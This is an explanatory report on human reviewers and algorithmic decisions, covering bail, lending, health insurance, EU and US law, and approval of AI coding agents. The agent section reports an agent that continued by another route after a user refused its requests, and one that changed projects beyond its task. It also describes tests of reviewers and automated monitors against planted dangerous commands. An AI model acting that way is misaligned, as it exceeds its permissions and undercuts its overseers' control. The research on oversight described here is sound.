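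The minority of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An adherence target would therefore have put the same pressure on both groups. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the other judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

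Skill also seems to last. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But 10% of 62 judges is only about six people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence about what sets those six apart as suggestive.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They had seen some facts the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, but had rarely questioned the defendant. A judge who held a proper hearing might have more to add.

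The law in this city also allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so by measuring misconduct, the study covered nearly all of their duty. In sentencing, a judge may also consider what punishment a person deserves. *Man and machine* cites research by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A judge might have a lawful reason to show mercy to a 19-year-old even if it raises the risk of another crime, but it is hard to think of a lawful reason to treat people differently by race.

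None of this shows that pressure to follow the algorithm would have improved the judges' decisions. Judges in the city face elections, and *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that those seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges returned to their old habits shortly afterwards. This pressure came from voters rather than employers, but it raised adherence and put more people in jail with little visible benefit.

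### Lenders whose staff added something

In lending, several newer studies found that overrides helped on average. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reported a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications better together than either did alone. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from a small number of corrections. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other. Their corrections spared qualified borrowers from rejection without significantly increasing risky approvals.

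In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated investment advice at a large European savings bank. They found that giving a banker the final say did not make the advice worse, and that customers were more likely to follow it.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. After receiving the AI's recommendation, an officer talked to the applicant online for about half an hour and then decided. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But the officer's changes reduced profit in about 43% of cases.

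The officers did better when their notes recorded things the AI could not easily know, such as whether the borrower's children would help to repay. Their contribution fell by about 1% of the amount lent when they came from the same town as the borrower, which is the favouritism that employers worry about. It also fell by about 0.7% of the amount lent when they were behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, so in that case the employer's own target was encouraging bad overrides.

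The estimate of what the AI would have earned is weaker evidence than Zalando's experiments. The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of these loans, so the researchers had to assume what the company would have done with the money. They also assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. The officers lent more per loan than the AI advised, which accounts for much of the extra profit.

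Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, in which a random half of lenders got more freedom to depart from an automated system's advice on trade credit. Those lenders had a larger reduction in credit risk than the other half.

### When a limit is justified

A correct override removes one of the algorithm's mistakes and a wrong one adds a mistake, so if all mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer's overrides help only when more than half of them are right. The required share changes if some mistakes are worse than others. For the judge in the earlier model, a release that goes wrong is three times as bad as a needless detention. Her overrides therefore help only if she is right more than 75% of the time when she releases someone against the algorithm's advice, and more than 25% of the time when she jails someone against it.

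A reviewer with little information of her own will struggle to reach these shares, unless the algorithm makes poor use of the facts they both have. The case for a limit is therefore strongest in jobs like the hiring managers', where the work is simple and a brief interview adds little. It is weaker where reviewers talk at length with the people involved, as the Chinese loan officers did, or where they notice the algorithm's errors, as staff did in Allegheny County.

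The employer also needs a measure of results that does not come from the algorithm, such as how long a worker stays or how much profit a product earns. An accuracy score based on the software's own labels, like the one in the moderation example, does not qualify. Zalando used its own software to predict which overrides would fail, but then checked those predictions against actual profits.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, penalizing only the overrides that turn out badly makes even a well-meaning reviewer too reluctant to disagree with the algorithm. This can happen even when the employer measures results well. If the employer made the consequences of all her mistakes more severe in the same proportion, whether or not she had agreed with the algorithm, she would be as willing to override as before. An employer should therefore act only when a reviewer's overrides, or overrides of a certain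 type, have done worse than the algorithm over many cases.

Managers may not distinguish good overrides from bad ones unless someone requires them to. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes an experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam in which managers penalized workers for overriding an AI even when the workers had made the better decision.

A general penalty can also discourage the wrong people. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and override the algorithm in 100 of them. Nine are right in 40 of their overrides and wrong in 60, and the tenth is right in 80 and wrong in 20. All mistakes are equally bad. The employer then introduces a penalty for overriding. The nine weak reviewers are overconfident, so each gives up only ten overrides, and those ten are right as often as the rest. The skilled reviewer knows which of her overrides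 are doubtful and gives up half of them, keeping 45 right ones and 5 wrong ones.

| Policy | Overrides | Errors compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may override freely | 1,000 | 120 more |
| Anyone may override, with a penalty | 860 | 122 more |
| Nobody may override | 0 | No difference |
| Only the skilled reviewer may override | 100 | 60 fewer |

The penalty makes reviewers follow the algorithm more often but slightly increases errors. The penalty would have helped if the weak reviewers had been as cautious as the skilled one. Hoffman and colleagues cite research suggesting that interviewers, at least, are often overconfident about their ability to judge candidates.

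### Alternatives to a penalty

The last row of the table suggests letting only reviewers with a good record override, but those reviewers are hard to identify. A reviewer who is right in 60% of her overrides will usually score between 50% and 70% over 100 overrides, so she can be hard to tell from someone who is guessing. The bail judges made about 110 overrides each on average. In more than half of these, the judge detained a defendant the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what that defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably.

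An employer can learn faster about types of override because it can combine everyone's cases. The car parts retailer could let merchants override the tool only for products with growing sales. Zalando could block the discounts that its software predicts will lose the most money and allow the rest. Neither policy gives anyone a reason to hide a disagreement. The employer could still record the blocked overrides and let a few through at random to check whether they would make results worse.

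An employer could also cap the number of overrides. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel, who found conditions under which such a cap is the company's best policy. A manager who has both useful information and favourites would have to choose the overrides that matter most to her, though she might still choose her favourites. A cap that an employer sets without measuring results is an adherence target, like the underwriter's at the lender described earlier.

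Feedback leaves the decision with the reviewer. For *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer usually set prices. When salespeople were about to quote a price, they saw their own model's price and could change their quote. Profits on those quotes were 11% higher than in a control group, even though the model lacked some of what the salespeople knew. Much of the gain seems to have come from salespeople following their own usual pricing more consistently. Feedback on results takes longer when the results take longer to appear, and a bail judge would never get any on the people she jailed.

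In July 2024, the Chinese lender began giving the default rate on officers' loans the same weight in their grades as the number of loans they approved. After that, officers' ties to a borrower's home town harmed results less, and what they learned about a borrower's business and family helped more. But pressure to keep up with colleagues did more harm, as did signs that an officer distrusted the AI, such as asking for documents it had already processed. The company also separated its loan approval and sales departments at around the same time, so the new grading may not explain all of these changes. Officers had to write down their reasons for every decision, not just for overrides.

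Employers could also show reviewers the reasons behind a recommendation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this made overrides more accurate without making them much more frequent. But language models can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, which may have the opposite effect. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers and saw no reasoning, a brief version or a long one. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more and use less of the knowledge that only they had. The study also cites evidence that justifications from language models can hinder human oversight.

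If reviewers as a group do not improve decisions and none of these changes helps, the employer can openly remove their discretion. It would save the money spent on their salaries and stop blaming them for decisions they cannot safely change, and the people affected would know that a machine had decided. But the employer would lose the minority of reviewers who do better than the algorithm and would need another way to catch a record attached to the wrong person. In some fields, it would also break a law that requires a human reviewer.

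## Laws that require a human reviewer, and what they leave to the employer

Many laws require a person to make certain decisions, or to be able to change what a machine has decided. Most don't limit how the employer sets that person's targets, caseload and pay, or disciplines her. A company can therefore obey the law by keeping a reviewer and still penalize her for disagreeing with the machine. Some newer laws and bills include protections for the reviewer, but the clearest law adopted so far covers only online labour platforms in the EU.

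### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". This right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer could try to avoid it simply by having an employee sign off on each score. Guidance from EU data protection authorities closes part of this gap by requiring that the human involvement be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a loan officer can have that authority and competence and still be held to a target of following the algorithm in 95% of cases.

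The EU's Court of Justice made the workaround riskier in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

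After the ruling, how much the score determined the decision matters more than whether a person signed it. The court gave no percentage, and a high rate of agreement between staff and scores could simply mean that the scores are good. But if a lender tells its staff in writing to match the score in 95% of files, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that document as evidence of how strongly the lender expects them to draw on the score. The ruling does not protect the loan officer, though, because Article 22 gives rights to the applicant and not to the employee who disagreed with the score.

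### The AI Act's word "support"

The EU's AI Act sets duties for both the makers of high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them, known as deployers. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. It also mentions automation bias. These requirements apply to the product, so an employer could buy a compliant system and still discipline reviewers for overriding it.

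Article 26, as published online by the European Commission, requires the employer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A reviewer who needs ten minutes to check a file and gets four arguably lacks the necessary support. But the next paragraph of the article preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures that the system's maker has specified. An employer could argue that this freedom includes setting caseloads.

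Those oversight measures may be a better way to limit the targets an employer sets. Deployers have to follow the maker's instructions for use. If the instructions for a credit-scoring system required reviewers to spend at least ten minutes per file, or to give a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, a bank that ignored them would break the law. The maker has little commercial reason to write such instructions, since they would make its product more expensive to use.

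Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include the reviewer's final decision, a regulator could use them to calculate adherence and check whether it jumped after a new target took effect. Before using a high-risk system, employers must tell workers and their representatives that the workers "will be subject" to it. That phrase clearly covers people whom the software evaluates, but it is less clear whether it covers a reviewer who only reads the software's recommendations about other people.

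The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, delayed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in other products. The first date covers AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second covers medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps the same duty to provide competence, training, authority and support.

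Companies preparing for the rules may be reading them narrowly. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that when teams are asked for proof of human oversight, they point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that a reviewer exists and whom she reports to, but it doesn't show what happens to her when she disagrees with the algorithm.

### Health insurance: who must sign a denial

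American insurance rules are more specific about how the decision must be made. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance published that February, Medicare's administrators wrote that when software predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, the prediction "alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate post-acute care services".

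That guidance describes almost exactly what the Lokken plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing, but it does not mention length-of-stay targets for coordinators. The insurer could have a proper reason on file for each denial even if such a target determined which cases reached a medical director.

California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024, covers insurers that the state regulates. According to BenefitsPRO (2024), the law bars insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary; a licensed physician or another licensed health professional must decide. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

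Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, comes closest to describing a real review. It requires a medical director to examine each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing fifty denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. But the law does not specify how long a review should take or forbid insurers to rank their doctors by speed. A doctor with four minutes for a case could open the file, glance at the nurse's recommendation and sincerely believe she had used her own judgment.

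A bill in the US House of Representatives would set similar rules nationally. According to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions*, from Rep. Landsman's office, the Doctor's Not AI Act would allow only a licensed professional with suitable expertise to make a medical-necessity denial, and only after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances. Insurers would also have to disclose their use of AI and note it in the administrative record, which would help a patient who appeals. But to show that the doctor had been under pressure, the patient would still need the kind of scorecards and personnel records that the UnitedHealth plaintiffs went to court to get.

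### Polish job centres: a final say that clerks rarely used

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk at the job centre interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions. The software then assigned a profile, which determined what help the person could receive. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, could receive very little help.

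The government presented the profile as advice and gave clerks the final say, but the clerks changed it in fewer than one case in 100. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, investigated the system. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas later wrote for the research organization AlgorithmWatch that clerks left the profile unchanged because they lacked time to think about it, feared repercussions from their supervisors, or believed that the computer was objective.

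Only the second reason is clearly an override penalty. The first could be the effect of a time quota, and the third is automation bias. The figures do not show how many profiles went unchanged for each reason, or how many the clerks left alone because they agreed with the software. Even so, the clerks changed so few profiles that they could have corrected only a few mistakes. Suppose the software gave 50 people in 1,000 the wrong profile. If clerks changed nine profiles and were right every time, 41 mistakes would have remained.

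The count may miss some disagreement, because a clerk who thought someone deserved more help could have entered a different answer and got another profile without overriding anything. Some Allegheny staff similarly reran their tool with different information.

Poland dropped the system in 2019. The country's audit office had criticized profiling as ineffective, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to decide what personal data the system could use. The ruling was not based on the clerks' failure to use their powers.

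The later EU rules would probably have made the system harder to defend. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court might well have treated the profile as the decision because clerks so rarely changed it. The AI Act's requirement that reviewers have authority would have added little, because the Polish clerks already had it. They needed time and some assurance that their supervisors would not hold an override against them.

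### The Home Office tool: one click or a written reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it after a long freedom of information dispute. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that, according to the training manuals, officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accepted one clicked a button and confirmed that other Home Office records were up to date.

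This is one-sided justification, written into a government's training material. The manuals don't show how often officials accepted a recommendation because they wanted to avoid the extra work.

The department described IPIC as a rules-based system, not AI, and said that a person remained responsible for every decision. Cigna made a similar point about PxDx. But whether a system is rules-based or AI makes no difference to an official deciding whether to write an explanation.

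Privacy International took its objections to the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, in 2025. Parliament rewrote the British version of Article 22 the same year. The new law treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Home Office can argue that an official reads each recommendation and may reject it, though critics can respond that rejecting one takes extra work. Whether that extra work matters legally will depend on how regulators interpret "meaningful".

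### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can cause harm. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can present the reviewer as a safeguard, and lawmakers and the public may worry less about the algorithm as a result. If the reviewer cannot catch its mistakes, people have accepted a faulty tool because of a safeguard that does not work. Green calls this a "false sense of security". Washington State, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition for certain purposes if high-impact decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

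He would let governments keep using both algorithms and human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the task. The agency would also have to give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the evidence was too weak, or if the algorithm violated fundamental rights, the agency could not use it, even with a human reviewer. Otherwise, the agency would publish its justification and wait for public review and approval.

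Poland's labour ministry would have struggled to meet that standard. Before using profiles to decide who got help, it would have had to show that busy clerks would notice and correct the wrong ones.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think oversight has purposes that Green's test could miss. They point out that a person may be there to treat someone with dignity, explain a decision or slow the process down, as well as to correct errors. A benefits clerk might catch few of the software's mistakes and still be the only person to whom a claimant can explain what happened. This is a fair objection to judging every reviewer by accuracy, but it does not help an agency that promised accuracy. An agency that has another purpose in mind could state it in its justification and offer evidence that reviewers serve it.

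Johann Laux, another legal scholar, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, but proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail. His proposals draw on democratic government, where officials must justify their decisions and others can check them. This refines Green's position more than it rebuts it, since both hold the institution responsible as well as the individual overseer.

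The evidence is also more mixed than Green's general conclusion suggests. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, and the Chinese loan officers added profit on average, but the bail judges and hiring managers did much worse. This variation supports his demand for evidence about the particular job, though it weakens any presumption that reviewers will fail.

The larger problem is that an agency would collect its evidence before reviewers came under pressure from their employer. Suppose that in a trial, reviewers have twenty minutes per file and no targets, and they catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The public approves the system. A year later the agency, short of money, cuts the time to six minutes and starts circulating override rates, and the reviewers catch 20. The original justification still describes the trial accurately, but not how the system now works. For Green's proposal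 to deal with override penalties, the approval would have to cover the working conditions as well as the software, and the agency would have to repeat the test whenever it changed them.

### Protection for people who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive regulates how employers treat human reviewers. It covers companies that organize work through apps, such as taxi and food delivery services, and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. These companies must have enough staff to oversee those decisions effectively. The staff must have the authority to override the software, and they receive "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

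For example, software might recommend closing a courier's account because he cancelled too many orders. An employee finds that a restaurant had closed without updating the app, and keeps the account open. The platform is not allowed to punish her for overriding the recommendation. The duty to provide enough staff could also support a complaint about quotas if they left employees too little time to review each account properly.

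A reviewer could still find it hard to prove retaliation. If a courier shows facts that suggest the platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform usually has to prove that it had another reason. As worded, the directive gives this advantage to people who perform platform work but not to the office staff who oversee the software. A platform that wanted to dismiss the employee who kept the account open could cite her productivity, and she would have to rely on whatever help national law gave her.

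EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, August 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft law but did not expect its main provisions to take effect until 1 January 2027.

In the United States, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. The bill would forbid employers to punish health professionals for overriding an AI system's output. It defines punishment broadly, to include a bad performance review, a missed raise, a heavier work schedule and a retaliatory investigation. It would also protect staff who decide on coverage for health insurers and hold a health care licence or certificate. naviHealth's coordinators and Cigna's medical directors would probably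 qualify. A violation could cost an employer up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations.

The table sets the bill against the five kinds of pressure that employers use.

| Pressure | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Adherence target | Forbid discipline for overriding, but leave room for targets defined by results, such as length of stay |
| Time quota | Set no minimum time per case |
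| One-sided justification | Require that staff can override "in a timely manner", but not forbid asking for reasons |
| Required approval | Probably forbid it for decisions within the professional's own scope of practice |
| One-sided blame | Stop the employer from punishing an override, but not a patient from suing over it |

A coordinator who missed a 1% length-of-stay target could struggle to win a case even under this bill. She would need to show that the company disciplined her for overriding the software, while the company would say that she had missed a business goal. Debby Day's improvement plan at Cigna concerned the speed of her work, so the bill might not have helped her.

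The bill also restricts what employers may do with "override data", meaning any record of how closely staff follow the software. Employers could not share such data about an identifiable person, except to inform patients or for legal proceedings. Managers could no longer meet to discuss how often a named nurse disagrees with the system. The rule might also hinder useful feedback, such as telling a supervisor that one nurse keeps dismissing correct sepsis alerts. Employers could still review how well the AI performs. They would also have to set up a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to examine their policies every quarter.

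National Nurses United has endorsed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill looks unlikely to pass, as LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* page in August 2026 listed no action since it was introduced and referred to committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California came much closer to enacting such a law when its legislature passed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who used their professional judgment in caring for patients. Hospitals and clinics would also have had to tell staff that they could override clinical software when they judged it appropriate for the patient (California State Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026). According to another analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version protected workers who complied with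 the software as well as those who overrode it. Protecting both was sensible because a nurse can also be blamed for following bad advice.

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly clears a patient and a nurse doesn't notice. The hospital or the software company might argue that they aren't liable because the real cause of the harm was her failure to override the software. The earlier version of the bill would have barred that argument, which would have addressed Green's worry that vendors and agencies can shift the blame to the person at the end of the process.

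A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers opposed the bill. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, it argued that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision, which could harm patients. The bill did limit overrides to a worker's scope of practice. Still, the sepsis figures partly support the objection, since a nurse can be right about most alerts and wrongly dismiss one for a patient who has sepsis. A narrower law could let a hospital discipline careless overrides, but no more harshly than equally careless agreement with the software.

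Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards that were outside the office's expertise. His message did not mention the provision on lawsuits. The federal bill could have the same problem, because it sends retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor but protects only overrides that meet the bill's clinical conditions. A labour agency can work out why a hospital fired a nurse, but it may need a clinician's help to decide whether her override was within her scope of practice.

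Despite the veto, unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). One of the bills Newsom signed, AB 1979, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care, and bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed staff. A nurse whose hospital graded her on following the software's recommendations could argue that the hospital had failed to take those steps. But the explicit protection against retaliation was in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

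## Approving the actions of AI agents

Most laws on human review are written for a person who gets one recommendation and makes one decision. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or sending messages, so the person overseeing it may make dozens of small decisions in an afternoon. Software developers started using agents first, so most of the evidence about overseeing them comes from programming.

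### What the person does

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. The agent reads the code, edits three files and then needs to install a software package. It pauses at an approval prompt until she allows or refuses the installation. She can also interrupt the agent while it works, for example if it starts rewriting the wrong page. When it finishes, she reads the changed lines and decides whether to add them to the shop's code.

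People can choose how many approval prompts they see. According to OpenAI, users of its coding tool, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, who now see far fewer prompts.

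If the agent's proposal counts as the recommendation, refusing an action, interrupting the agent and throwing away its finished code are all overrides. Refusing takes one click, but the developer may then have to explain what she wants instead or do the step herself, whereas approving lets the work continue.

### One task, many decisions

A hotline supervisor in Allegheny County gets one score per report, but an agent's task can produce far more decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Codex in which agents took 10,000 actions. Most stayed within the limits where Codex could act freely, but 720 did not, and each of those would have interrupted a person under manual approval. An automated reviewer handled them instead and refused seven. A person who spent 20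 seconds on each prompt would have needed four hours to find those seven.

Early mistakes also carry forward. If the agent in the checkout example wrongly assumes that the shop stores prices in dollars instead of cents, its next ten edits can each look sensible but be wrong, and they will stay wrong even if the reviewer rejects the eleventh.

A refusal may not stop the agent either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. A loan officer who overrides a credit score does not face these problems, because the score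 cannot take actions itself.

Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that the volume of code from such systems quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 69% said line-by-line review could not keep up. Anthropic says business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. If the same reviewers spend the same total hours, each change gets 20% less of their time.

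### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

Neither figure includes actions that never triggered a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the tool approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

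In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who read the agent's code carefully, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

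Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how quickly they approved actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported looser approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

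People do refuse some agent actions in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the requested actions but only 40% of the other seven, or about 73% overall. Most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about one in five let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

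Those 18 prompts described everyday events in plain language. A developer may see hundreds of prompts, many about commands whose effects aren't immediately obvious.

### How often people interrupt or send work back

Experienced users of Claude Code approve more in advance, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

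*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate in independent data from almost 18,000 sessions, shared by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported that it had failed. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version the developer saved.

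The two datasets differ on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, while Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The open-source volunteers were early adopters, and many may have had no manager, so their habits may not match those of employees.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of those plans. So people who oversee agents often disagree with them, but mostly about the plan or the result, and rarely at an approval prompt.

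### Why almost everyone clicks "allow"

Most of the actions that agents propose may be sound. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which was under no pressure from a deadline or a boss, approved about 99% of the actions it checked, though it missed about 10% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its technology and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. If 10 prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all prompts and one who never reads them approves 100%, so the approval rate is a poor way to distinguish the two reviewers.

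To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers were working in a test environment, not on code they would have to keep using. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it could also arise because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Still, 13.6% is very low, and no employer was pushing these people to approve, so checking can be poor even without a penalty for overrides.

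The developer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that the automated check let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

There is also some evidence that reviewers are under pressure. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to say so, but the correlation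 was weak (about 0.2), and a survey cannot show whether the pressure came first.

Work can also make people more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they checked requests more closely at work than on personal projects.

A company could separate these explanations by planting harmless imitations of dangerous prompts, some early in a session and some late, in teams with and without a tight delivery target. If both groups caught fewer of them late in the session, fatigue would be the likely cause. If the teams with the target did worse from the start, that would point to pressure. The company would also need experts to check a random sample of approved actions to learn how many of the agent's ordinary proposals were sound.

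Past approvals alone cannot show which actions a user wants to allow. This matters because some researchers want software to learn from them what to permit. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than what the user wants. A developer who approved everything on the day of a deadline could set a permanent rule without meaning to.

### Amazon's outages and the sign-off rule

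In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that the reference to AI's role had disappeared from the document before the meeting.

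The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written of a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon told the newspaper that its review of the website's availability was "part of normal business". The Decoder's headline on the same news, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, describes the senior engineers' new job fairly well.

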